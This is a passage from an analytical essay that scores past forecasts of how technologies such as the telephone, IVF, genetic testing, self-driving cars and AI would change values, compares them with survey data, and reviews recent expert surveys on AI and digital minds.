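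Kahn and Wiener thought Western culture had been moving in this direction for seven or eight centuries, with interruptions such as Puritan England. They made a "surprise-free" projection, assuming that the 13 trends would continue without disruption from war, depression or a new mass movement. In the resulting rich "postindustrial" society, people would care less about work, achievement, advancement and the national interest, and secular, humanistic and "perhaps self-indulgent" standards would become central.

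The forecast is hard to score for two reasons. Kahn and Wiener wrote that all 13 trends were very likely to continue for at least 33 years, but later called it an open question whether the sensate trend would. The forecast was also conditional on great wealth. Their best estimate for American output was near the top of a range that reached more than $15,000 per person in 1965 prices, roughly twice the actual figure for 2000. If values did not change as forecast, they could therefore attribute this to the shortfall in wealth.

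### Forecasts collected for the Navy

Analysts at the Westinghouse company compiled more forecasts for the US Navy, which wanted to know how cultural change might affect it. The result, Westinghouse's *Potential Impacts of Cultural Change on the Navy in the 1970's* (1972), is now in the US defence archive. It shows how much the experts disagreed:

- The law professor Charles Reich saw a revolution of the young that would first change culture and then politics.
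- Kahn expected the 1970s to be a "Counter-Reformation" with a return to traditional values, and cited the rise of fundamentalist religion.
- The writer Irving Kristol thought the youth movement was strong enough to prevent any return to normality.
- The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that commitment to productivity, discipline and achievement was weakening, and that one of several rival movements would replace it at the core of Western culture.
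- Toffler thought people were becoming less attached to things, places and one another, and would move home more often.

Kahn had now forecast both a long secular trend and a religious reaction. The two forecasts are compatible if the reaction is short, but Kahn gave no date for its end, so almost any change in religion would fit one of them.

The Westinghouse analysts concentrated on what was likely to happen and were wary of planning a whole society around it. They doubted that people of their own time would have enjoyed living in a world the Victorians had planned in detail.

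### Why the forecasts are difficult to score

In the same issue of Daedalus, the social scientist Fred Charles Iklé asked how anyone could tell a good social prediction from a bad one. He separated predictions that guide decisions from those that merely entertain. To guide a decision, a forecaster has to compare the results of different actions, but people can observe only the results of the action they take. Someone who buys shares in Ford can later look up what shares in Chrysler would have earned, but someone who buys a Ford car will never know for certain how they would have fared with a Chrysler. A forecast that a technology will change values has the same problem, because nobody can observe the same country without the technology.

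Iklé also distinguished predicting facts from predicting how people will judge them. A meteorologist asked about a trip to Paris next July knows which temperatures people find comfortable but not how hot it will be. A chemist inventing a perfume can predict its boiling point but not whether anyone will like the smell. Forecasters of social change are often unsure both what will happen and how people will judge it.

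What people consider important can also change, so they may lose interest in what forecasters were trying to predict. In 1967 nearly everyone who wrote about the coming decades emphasised space travel. Iklé wondered whether people in 2000 would take as little interest in a new space mission as people in 1967 took in a new dam in Oklahoma. Forecasters also tend to choose topics that are bothering them at the time. Iklé pointed out that the Commission's agenda was almost identical to that of President Johnson's "Great Society" programme, announced the year before the Commission met.

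Vague wording also makes the forecasts hard to check. To test whether "civic virtues" rose, one researcher might measure voter turnout, another volunteering, and a third trust in other people. If these measures moved in different directions, the forecaster could later pick one that fit the forecast and claim success.

### Comparing the forecasts with surveys

Nobody regularly surveyed American values in the 1960s in enough detail to provide a good baseline. Rescher called for an annual "Social Report" to supply such data. The General Social Survey began in 1972 and the World Values Survey in 1981, so neither recorded any changes in the late 1960s.

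Survey organisations asked national samples in 1968, 1971, 1974 and 1981 to rank the psychologist Milton Rokeach's 18 "terminal values", which are goals such as freedom and equality. Inglehart had emphasised how stable the rankings were, but Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach (1989), in *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981*, pointed out exceptions, especially a sharp fall in the ranking of equality.

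In another survey series, which began in 1976, Americans say which social value matters most to them. Science Codex's *Americans want self-respect, more than ever* reports the 2007 results from 1,500 adults. The figures below for security, belonging and fun come from this series.

The table compares each forecast with the closest available measure. A forecast counts as wrong if the measure moved in the opposite direction or hardly moved.

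| Forecast | Forecaster | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic security will matter less | Rescher's respondents | Security as top value: 20.6% (1976), 12.4% (2007) | Right |
| Group acceptance will matter more | Rescher's respondents | A sense of belonging lost importance after 1986 | Wrong |
| Social welfare will matter more | Rescher's respondents | Equality fell sharply in Rokeach's rankings by 1981 | Wrong |
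| Personal liberty will matter less | Rescher's respondents | Would let an atheist speak in public: about 65% (1972), 75% (2000) | Wrong |
| Independence will matter less | Rescher's respondents | Between 1964 and 1973, men came to value self-direction in children more and obedience less | Wrong |
| Patriotism will weaken | Rescher's respondents; Kahn and Wiener | "Very proud" to be American: about three-quarters in the early 1980s, still over 70% in 1999 | Wrong |
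| Optimism about solving human problems will fall | Rescher's respondents | Long-running questions are about people's own lives | Untestable |
| Civic virtues and reasonableness will matter more | Rescher's respondents | No agreed measure | Untestable |
| Secular standards will become central | Kahn and Wiener | No religion: 5% (1972), 14% (2000) | Right |
| Self-indulgence will increase | Kahn and Wiener | Fun and excitement as top value: 4.5% (1976), 9.3% (2007) | Right |
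| Work will matter less | Kahn and Wiener | Would keep working if rich: about 70% in 1973, little change by 2000 | Wrong |
| Traditional values will return in the 1970s | Kahn | Sex before marriage "not wrong at all": 27% (1972), 39% (1978) | Wrong |
| Americans will move home more often | Toffler | Moved in the past year: about 20% in the 1960s, 16% in 2000 | Wrong |
| A rival movement will take over the cultural core | Etzioni | He did not say which movement | Untestable |

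Three of the 11 testable forecasts were right. Someone tossing a coin to choose between "rise" and "fall" would get three or fewer right about one time in nine.

The three successes need qualification. Kahn and Wiener were right that secularism and self-indulgence would increase, but "central" is a strong word when 86 per cent of Americans still had a religion and fewer than one in ten put fun first. Security may have become less important partly because Americans were better educated. Among people who had not finished high school, the share who put security first rose slightly, to 28.6 per cent. As this group shrank, the national share would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind.

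Whether the optimism forecast came true depends on how optimism is measured. According to Pew Research Center figures, Americans expected their own lives in five years' time to rate 7.9 out of 10 in 1964 and 7.7 in a survey some time after 1989, so by this measure optimism hardly changed. But Americans felt as positive about the country as about themselves only in the 1950s and early 1960s, so answers to a question about the nation might have supported the forecast.

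### Comparison with the no-change benchmark

None of these forecasters gave percentages, so a skill score cannot be calculated. But six of the eight failed forecasts got the direction of change wrong, which put them further from the result than a forecast of no change. In the other two, on patriotism and work, opinion moved so little that a forecast of no change would have been hard to beat.

The forecasters might have beaten the benchmark of no change in the three cases where they got the direction right, depending on the figures they chose. For example, any forecast between 4.2 and 20.6 per cent for the share of people putting security first in 2007 would have been closer than the benchmark. Overall, a prediction that American values would stay the same would probably have been more accurate than these experts' forecasts.

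Eleven forecasts are a very small sample, and they are not independent, since several were about individualism. The sample also leaves out every forecast without a matching survey question. Some results would change with a different measure. The share of Americans whose most important value was "warm relationships with others" rose from 16.2 to 20.9 per cent between 1976 and 2007, which would make the forecast about group acceptance right. Belief in God remained very common, which would make the forecast about secular standards look much weaker.

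### What the forecasters missed

Rescher's list of values does not include attitudes to homosexuality, and none of the 20 technologies in the game had an obvious connection with them. By 2000, 29 per cent of Americans considered same-sex relations "not wrong at all", well over twice the share in 1973, and most of the increase came after 2000. The forecasters' backgrounds may have made such changes harder for them to notice. Paul Ylvisaker, a member of the Commission on the Year 2000, complained at one of its meetings that it had no members young enough to represent a large part of the population.

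Iklé (1971), in *Social Forecasting and the Problem of Changing Values*, similarly asked whether anyone could have predicted, 15 or 20 years earlier, that Western abortion laws would become more liberal, and called the question "pertinent, though perhaps embarrassing" for forecasters. The laws had been steadily liberalized over the previous 10 to 15 years, mainly, Iklé thought, because values had changed. Extrapolating from legal changes would not always have helped, since some Eastern European countries had relaxed their abortion laws and then tightened them, or done the reverse.

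Iklé advised postponing decisions that people might regret if their values changed. In 1967 he suspected that Americans would come to care more about wilderness, even if most preferred at the time to exploit it commercially. A government that preserves a forest can still allow logging later, but it cannot easily restore a cleared forest. Officials could therefore protect a forest without knowing how many people would want it in 2000.

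## Predictions about particular technologies and what happened

A prediction about one technology is usually easier to check than a forecast of a whole country's values, because people can look at what happened once the technology was in use. Predictions with known dates survive for the telephone, online privacy, IVF, genetic testing, self-driving cars and AI, and most are issue forecasts.

### The telephone

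In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool examined how well people had foreseen the telephone's effects on society. Pool collected 186 predictions made over 65 years (Book and Frontani, *Forecasting the Internet*, 2002). Some were only about how people would use the telephone, while others were about how society would change as a result. Pool thought the best forecasters were those who had considered the technology and its market together.

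Privacy was one of the issues people foresaw. Elon University's *1870s*, a history that draws on Pool's book, describes how switchboard operators and neighbours on shared lines listened to other people's calls. Wiretaps and sales calls came later. But the telephone also protected privacy, because people could exchange information without writing it down, and relatives could ring instead of turning up at the door. Predicting a dispute about telephones and privacy was therefore more accurate than predicting only a loss of privacy.

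Many of the other predictions contradicted one another. Some people thought the telephone would help criminals, while some journalists and reformers thought it would defeat crime. Some expected it to draw people out of the cities, while others credited it with making skyscrapers practical. Because people predicted opposite effects, some of them were bound to be right. A more specific prediction, that the postal service would lose business, was wrong for more than a century, as American mail volume kept growing until 2006.

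The predictions that came closest to forecasting values did badly or can't be checked. John J. Carty, an engineer at AT&T, expected a world telephone system to lead people to a common language and join them in "one brotherhood", but two world wars followed. Others thought the telephone would make people less lonely, but nobody measured loneliness in the 1880s.

People also misjudged how technologies would be used. Many expected the telephone to become a way of broadcasting. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) describes a service in Hungary that from 1893 sent news, concerts and lectures over telephone lines and eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. Radio later made such services unnecessary.

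It is hard to say what the telephone changed, even in hindsight. According to the journalist Rayman, the sociologist Claude Fischer thought it impossible to prove that the telephone had caused the social effects people attributed to it. Pool had the same trouble and wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

Book and Frontani applied Pool's method to 244 predictions about the internet that appeared in the press between 1993 and 1995. They did not grade the predictions, because most were too vague to measure. Two measurable ones were about the number of users. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed a billion by 2000, and the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf predicted 300 million by the end of the decade. The actual figure for 2000 was around 400 million.

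### The end of privacy

Pool also predicted in 1968 that by 2018 a person would be able to find out anything about anyone without leaving their desk. In an interview on the Arizona station KNAU (2018), the presenter found this spookily accurate and thought of Google and Facebook. In the same essay, Pool raised the issue of whether people would have a legal right to search like this, but he made no forecast about values, declining to guess how society would balance knowledge against privacy.

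In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin argued that cheap cameras and databases would spread regardless of the law, and that people should insist on being able to watch the powerful in return. He expected some privacy to survive, mainly at home. In 1999 Scott McNealy, head of the computer company Sun Microsystems, told reporters, "You have zero privacy anyway. Get over it." In January 2010 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that people had become comfortable sharing more information with more people, and that the social norm had evolved.

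Brin's claim was mainly about what technology would make possible, and McNealy's was about what it had already done. Only Zuckerberg's was directly about a norm, and it described a change that had supposedly already happened. Many commentators nevertheless took all three as forecasts that people would stop caring about privacy. Brey reports that the ethicists who developed techno-moral scenarios also thought privacy might become a less important principle in a society full of personal information.

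Surveys give little support to that forecast. Harris polls classed 22 per cent of Americans as unconcerned about privacy in 1999 and 10 per cent in 2003. A few months after Zuckerberg's remark, the Pew Research Center reported that 71 per cent of social network users aged 18 to 29 had changed their privacy settings, a higher share than among older users. In later Pew surveys, 79 per cent of Americans in 2019 and 81 per cent in 2023 were worried about how companies used their data. The share worried about the government's use of data rose from 64 to 71 per cent over the same period.

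People may worry more about privacy because the threats to it have grown, even if they value it no more than before. The same people also hand over a great deal of personal information every day, which Zuckerberg could cite as evidence that the norm had changed.

But how much people disclosed on Facebook depended partly on the site's design. In *Silent Listeners* (2013), Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti followed about 5,000 Facebook users at one American university from 2005 to 2011. For several years they showed less and less to strangers. The trend stopped or reversed around the time of Zuckerberg's remark, after the company changed the site's settings and interface. An observer who saw only the increase in sharing could easily have mistaken a change in the software for a change in values. In 2019 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would concentrate on private, encrypted messaging because he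 expected people to want more of it.

The forecast that privacy would fade therefore looks wrong so far, at least judging by what people say they care about. It could still come true in a narrower form, because people may stop minding one kind of exposure and start minding another, as the comments about Google Glass suggested. A general question about "privacy" would not detect this change.

### In vitro fertilisation

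Leon Kass, an American physician and ethicist, began writing against IVF in 1971, seven years before the first IVF baby was born. In the title of one of the early articles listed in Contemporary Thinkers' *assisted reproductive technology*, he asked whether IVF amounted to unethical experiments on the unborn. He argued that nobody could show in advance that the procedure was safe for the child, who could not consent to the risk. He also warned that each step would set a precedent for the next, so treating infertile married couples would lead to other uses, including embryo research and perhaps cloning.

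Kass's warning about the safety of IVF is still in dispute, and the evidence is mixed. *And They Make Fun of Leon Kass*, a post by the religious magazine First Things, says later studies proved him right. In a large Australian study from 2012, Davies and colleagues found birth defects in 8.3 per cent of births after assisted conception and 5.8 per cent of others. When they allowed for differences between the parents, most of the excess for standard IVF disappeared, but it remained for a variant in which doctors inject a single sperm into the egg. The ethicist Lantos, in *IVF, Culture Wars, and "Joy"*, recalls that James Watson assumed IVF babies would have birth defects. More than ten million people have now been born through IVF, and most are healthy. Kass was right that safety was a serious question, but the worst fears of the time did not come true.

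Kass's warning about precedents was a good forecast of issues, since surrogacy, donated eggs, genetic tests on embryos and embryo research all followed. It was also a forecast about values, because he expected people who had accepted one step to find the next easier to accept. That forecast has been less accurate. Gallup has found for years that only about one American in ten considers cloning humans morally acceptable.

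In August 1978, days after the first IVF birth, Gallup found that 60 per cent of Americans favoured IVF and 28 per cent opposed it. More than half said they would be willing to use it themselves. These figures conflict with the common account of IVF as a technology that horrified the public until people got used to it. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* points out that the hostile reactions in the news were not typical of public opinion. The critics were religious leaders, scientists and politicians, and later writers seem to have remembered them better than the poll. Opinion may have softened earlier, when IVF was still only an idea, but the 1978 figure limits how much habituation could have happened afterwards.

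*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that in repeated Australian polls, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001. A forecast of no change would have been 9 points too low, while a forecast of a dramatic rise to, for example, 97 per cent would have been 11 points too high.

American figures from 2024 look similar, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. Gallup found that 82 per cent considered IVF morally acceptable, and in a Pew Research Center (2024) survey 70 per cent called access to it a good thing. More than 50 years after Kass first wrote about IVF, opinion remained far more divided on destroying leftover embryos, which 49 per cent in Gallup's poll found acceptable and 43 per cent did not. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), four in ten neither supported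 nor opposed banning the destruction of embryos.

Acceptance in this area can also fall. The share of Americans who find it acceptable to have children outside marriage dropped nine points in one year, to 58 per cent, according to Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll* (2026).

### Four Dutch futures for genetic testing

In 1999 the Rathenau Institute, which advises the Dutch parliament on technology, published scenarios for predictive medicine in 2010. Predictive medicine means estimating a healthy person's risk of future illness, for example from their genes. Kruijff and Schreuder (1999), in *Toekomstscenario's Voorspellende Geneeskunde*, picked the two uncertainties they thought mattered most: how quickly scientists would learn about the risks of disease, and how much the public would use that knowledge. Combining them gave four scenarios:

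| | Knowledge grows quickly | Knowledge grows gradually |
|---|---|---|
| **The public uses it a lot** | *Grip on Genes*: most people learn their genetic profile, often at birth, and take drugs that act on their genes | *Conscious Behaviour*: a cult of health, in which smokers and overweight people pay more for insurance and have poorer job prospects |
| **The public uses it little** | *Carpe Diem*: people fear misuse of their data, avoid tests and live for today | *Measured Use*: people weigh tests against the anxiety they cause, and see illness as part of life |

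By 2010 gene therapy had developed more slowly than in *Grip on Genes*. European regulators approved their first gene therapy only in 2012. Kruijff and Schreuder had said in their review of trends that the prospects for gene therapy were slim over the next ten years, so *Grip on Genes* went against their own expectations.

Public use was also low where it was measured. Around 2010, only about a quarter of pregnant Dutch women took the standard screening test for Down's syndrome, compared with about nine in ten in Denmark. Most younger Dutch women had to pay for the test, so attitudes alone don't explain the difference. Dutch law still restricted the medical questions employers could ask job applicants, and from 2006 health insurers had to accept everyone for basic cover at the same premium.

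*Measured Use* therefore came closest, but this is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. Kruijff and Schreuder chose the two axes so that the four scenarios would cover every combination, which made it almost certain that one scenario would look roughly right. They also did not say which scenario they thought likely.

Several of the issues they described did arise, though not always by 2010 or in the Netherlands. In *Measured Use*, people can easily order genetic tests over the internet, as customers of the American company 23andMe could from 2007. In *Carpe Diem*, newspapers regularly report misuse of medical databases. In 2023, hackers obtained data on 6.9 million 23andMe customers. After the company filed for bankruptcy in 2025, customers worried about who would buy their genetic data.

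The scenarios also differ in what people value. In *Conscious Behaviour*, people most want to live long without pain or disability, while in *Carpe Diem* they care more about friends, family and present pleasure. Kruijff and Schreuder also tentatively forecast a change in values. They thought people might become less accepting of those with disabilities or chronic illness if they came to believe that those people could have prevented their condition. To check any of this, someone would have had to ask a sample of Dutch people the same questions in 1999 and 2010.

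### Crash dilemmas and real crashes

For several years the best-known moral question about self-driving cars was whom they should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. In 2016 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported in *Science* that 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but that people were reluctant to buy such a car themselves.

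On the Moral Machine, the website that made the question famous, visitors saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and chose one. For example, a car with failed brakes could hit an elderly man on the crossing or swerve into a barrier and kill the child inside. The scenes varied in the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the possible victims, whether they were people or pets, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. This last preference was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

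Awad and colleagues wrote that machines would soon be making such choices without supervision. Events on the road have not borne out this issue forecast so far. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. American crash investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and so failed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at a phone.

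In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report. In 2025 a jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which a driver relying on its Autopilot system had reached for a dropped phone.

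None of these cars weighed one victim against another. They raised questions about whether a car recognises what is in front of it, whether a person can supervise a machine that rarely fails, what companies tell regulators, and who pays. Engineers had known about the supervision problem for decades. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Some people had foreseen these issues, but crash dilemmas got more public attention.

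Defenders of the dilemmas reply that cars make similar but less dramatic choices. A car that gives a cyclist more room may have to drive closer to a lorry, which shifts a small risk from one person to another. Over millions of journeys, such choices will affect who gets hurt. This is a good argument for studying how cars distribute risk, but users of the Moral Machine website answered a different question. Their answers are also not a forecast of future values. They record what people preferred when almost none of them had ridden in a driverless car, and the volunteers were disproportionately young men.

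### Scoring ETICA on AI

ETICA's researchers finished in 2011 and looked 10 to 15 years ahead, so their forecast period is ending. People still argue about all six of the main issues they listed for AI, from gaps in responsibility to the digital divide, so all six predictions appear to have been correct.

ETICA's record looks less impressive when compared with the issues that are prominent now. The *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, gives an independent list of 13 risks of general-purpose AI. Three clearly match ETICA's headings: job losses, threats to privacy, and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. The other ten are fake content used to harm people, manipulation of public opinion, hacking, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable output, bias, loss of control, market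 concentration, damage to the environment, and copyright.

Three out of 13 is a harsh score for ETICA. Its list included the moral worth of machines, which is still debated but which Bengio's group left out. A generous judge might also match "gaps in responsibility" with unreliable output, and ETICA covered some relevant subjects under its other technologies. Still, the exercise shows how much the result depends on which list the judge starts from.

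Some omissions, such as the dispute over copyright, are easy to excuse. That dispute arose because companies trained AI systems on enormous amounts of other people's writing and art, and in 2011 hardly anyone expected this to work so well. The omission of loss of control is harder to excuse, since writers had discussed it for decades.

ETICA anticipated some of the ethical issues with robots, but it was wrong about the form that artificial companions would take. Its researchers examined companion robots, and people do now worry about emotional attachment to machines, but most of the companions turned out to be chatbots on phones. Their work on military robots matches later events more closely, as governments have spent years negotiating over autonomous weapons. ETICA didn't forecast how attitudes to these technologies would change, so we can't judge its accuracy on that.

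### Why these cases give no hit rate

A success rate calculated from these cases would be meaningless, because they are not a random sample. People remember striking successes, such as Pool's prediction about 2018, and spectacular failures, such as the decision of Western Union's president in 1876 to turn down Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents. A commenter on the forum post *Futurism's Track Record* warned about this bias.

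The predictions that later writers remember can give a false picture of how often predictions came true, and without the forgotten ones nobody can tell whether that picture is too favorable or too harsh. Suppose people made 1,000 predictions about a technology and 200 came true. If later writers remembered 50 of the 200 successes and 50 of the 800 failures, half of the remembered predictions would be right, compared with a fifth of all the predictions. If they instead remembered a larger share of the failures than of the successes, the predictions would seem less accurate than they were.

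Judging in hindsight adds a second distortion. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who weren't, and they also saw different facts in the account as relevant. Someone who knows about Google will read more into Pool's sentence than a reader in 1968 could have. Hindsight also makes it easy to count a vague warning as a correct prediction. "Safety" in Kass's articles could mean a slightly higher rate of birth defects or a catastrophe, so a judge who already knows the result can pick the meaning that fits it.

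A proper record would need every prediction from a defined set of sources, with the scoring rules fixed before anyone looked up the outcomes. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest. It compared a large set of American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions by people with technical expertise were only slightly more accurate than others, if at all.

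### Issues, attitudes and sources of error

With those limits in mind, the cases can still show where forecasters went wrong:

| Case | Issue forecasts | Value forecasts | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Disputes over privacy and crime arose | World brotherhood did not follow | How people would use it |
| Online privacy | Easy searches for personal data arrived | Little sign that people stopped caring | Reading values from behaviour |
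| IVF | Disputes over safety, embryos and later uses arose | Acceptance of later steps only partly followed | How far acceptance would spread |
| Predictive medicine | Online tests and data misuse arose, some of it late | Nobody measured the attitudes | Speed of the science, in two scenarios |
| Self-driving cars | Crash dilemmas got attention but did not cause the main problems | None | How the technology would fail |
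| AI and robots (ETICA) | All six main AI issues are live, but many others are missing | None | What the technology would become |

Forecasters foresaw issues more often than changes in attitude, partly because issue forecasts are easier to get right. "Privacy will be a problem" comes true if enough people complain, whereas a value forecast has to get the direction of a change right, and sometimes its size. Forecasters also made far fewer value forecasts. Two of the six cases contain none, and in another nobody collected the data needed to check them.

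Most errors in issue forecasts came from mistakes about the technology or its use. ETICA's researchers could hardly list the problems of systems that nobody had imagined, and the Moral Machine's designers imagined a car that perceived everything clearly and only had to choose what to do. The errors in value forecasts came instead from assumptions about people's attitudes. Carty, Kass and the people who announced the end of privacy were broadly right about what technology would make possible, but they wrongly assumed that attitudes would change to match.

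In Wise's larger sample, predictions about the effects of technologies were also significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. This supports the pattern but does not prove it, because those effects included many things besides values, such as changes in work and trade.

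## Forecasts of how advanced AI could change human values

Several research groups now ask experts how AI will change people's values, and some ask the public the same moral questions about AI every year or two. Few earlier forecasters had such a baseline, so these experts' forecasts should be easier to check if they are specific enough.

### What experts expect by 2035

One of the broadest surveys is *Being Human in 2035*, by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center in the United States. The centre invited more than 2,000 technologists, academics and policy specialists, and 301 answered at least one question between December 2024 and February 2025. Half expected AI to change "the essence of being human", including what people value, about equally for better and worse. Another 23 per cent expected mostly bad changes and 16 per cent mostly good ones. Sixty-one per cent expected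 the change to be "considerable" or "dramatic".

The experts also considered 12 human traits and were pessimistic about nine of them. The trait closest to values was trust in widely shared values and cultural norms, where 48 per cent expected mostly negative change and 10 per cent mostly positive. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The centre also polled the American public, and 101.1 FM The Answer's *Impact by AI on 12 core human capacities worsens by 2035* reports some of the results:

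| Trait | Experts: mostly negative / positive | Public: mostly negative / positive |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking deeply about complex subjects | 50% / 21% | 53% / 14% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 45% / 12% | 49% / 8% |
| Ability to act independently | 44% / 29% | 49% / 11% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48% / 16% | 43% / 17% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% / 18% | 42% / 9% |

These answers combine a forecast with a value judgement. Suppose that by 2035 most people ask an AI system before making a hard moral decision, and regard doing so as responsible, much like seeing a doctor about a lump. Someone answering in 2025 might call this a decline in moral judgement, while someone in 2035 might call it an improvement. Nobody could determine in 2035 who was right, because the centre did not say how to measure the traits. The experts were also not a random sample.

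*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the centre's next survey, which 386 experts answered in the winter of 2025–26. Of these, 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years, and 56 per cent expected AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions once that happens. The experts worried most about the loss of human agency, and noted that people already defer to AI in situations that call for moral reasoning.

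Some essays in the 2026 survey contain more specific forecasts about values. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo expects AI to be such tempting company that people give up solitude and realise too late that they needed it. Greg Sherwin, a technology consultant, expects some people to form "analog communities" with few digital devices. If both are right, most people will value solitude less and a minority will value it more.

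The Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions that can later be scored. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. In the summer of 2026, the median expert in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* thought American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month, and expected the figure to reach $1,500 by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. The experts expected average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. According to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, they also expect 15 per cent of adults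 to use AI companions by 2030 and 30 per cent by 2040.

These figures are useful as conditions for a forecast of values, because attitudes to AI companions will probably depend on how many people have one. They are not themselves forecasts of moral attitudes, since a person who would want $1,500 to give up a chatbot may still see nothing wrong with insulting it.

### Forecasts about digital minds

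*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) gives the most specific forecasts of how AI could change values, based on a survey of 67 experts in February and March 2025. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, such as feeling pain. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20 per cent chance that one would exist by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance that one would exist by 2050.

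Caviola and Saad then told the experts to assume that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040, using machine learning, and to describe the world ten years later:

| Forecast for ten years after the first digital mind | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Citizens who want them to have basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Citizens who also want them to have civil rights, such as self-ownership | 30% |
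| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |

Assuming that only people who believe in digital minds would want to protect them, these medians imply that about five in six believers would favour protection and half would favour civil rights. So the experts expected belief to lead to some moral concern much more often than to support for equality. Their answers varied widely, most of all on politics, where the middle half spanned almost 59 percentage points.

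Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Such people may also overestimate how readily others will come to agree with them.

Unlike most value forecasts, these specify a population, a question and a condition. But nobody has a reliable test for subjective experience, so people may never agree on when the first digital mind appeared and the ten years began. A sceptic in 2050 could say that none had appeared yet and that the forecasts therefore did not apply. Forecasters could avoid this problem by asking what share of citizens will hold each belief in 2050, whatever has happened by then.

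### Which way public opinion is moving

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run its survey on AI, morality and sentience since 2021. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) describe the 2021 and 2023 results, which covered 3,500 people. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that between those years Americans became significantly more likely to attribute mental faculties to AI and more concerned about its welfare. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), the same survey found that 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel.

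Support for banning the development of sentient AI has also grown, from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). Each survey had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rise from one survey to the next could be largely chance, but the rise over the whole period is probably real.

People can support a ban because they do not want AI to suffer or because they fear it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so fear is probably part of the reason. Growing support for a ban is therefore poor evidence that people are coming to think AI's welfare matters.

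In 2024, 17 per cent of Americans believed that sentient AI already existed, 45 per cent did not, and 38 per cent were unsure. With so many people undecided, opinion could still move quickly in either direction. Results also depend on the sample. In a second sample from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, 57 per cent supported the ban, 9 points lower than in the first. This difference is larger than the change over three years, so a researcher who switched samples could report a trend that never happened.

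In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 23 per cent of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 per cent trusted it little or not at all. But many people confide in chatbots and ask them for advice on important life issues, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026). Forecasters should therefore track how people use AI as well as what they say about it.

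### How gaps in the law affect values

Most of these surveys treat a change in values as a direct response to technology. Hopster and Maas (2023), in *The technology triad*, argue that law is also part of the explanation. They separate problems that existing norms can solve from disruptions that put the norms themselves in doubt. For example, lawyers can ask how the laws of war apply to a weapon that chooses its own targets. But if no human is responsible for what the weapon does, the idea of just conduct in war may no longer apply to it.

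Such disruptions can travel through the law to values, or through values to the law. If governments automate legal decisions, people may come to care more about speed and less about transparency. If AI makes pictures and stories abundant, people may value creativity differently, and legislators may then have to reconsider what copyright is for. Hopster and Maas propose three steps for tracing these effects:

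1. Identify a technology that puts existing norms in doubt.
2. Compare how ethicists and lawyers each explain the disruption and what they recommend.
3. Look for changes in values that will affect the law, and changes in the law that will affect values.

Hopster and Maas use privacy as a historical example. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which set rules for how organisations collect and use personal data. Hopster and Maas argue that the law helped to replace an older idea of privacy as secrecy with the idea that information should flow only where appropriate. Someone who looked only at technology and morals might instead have predicted that digital services would lead people to give up on privacy.

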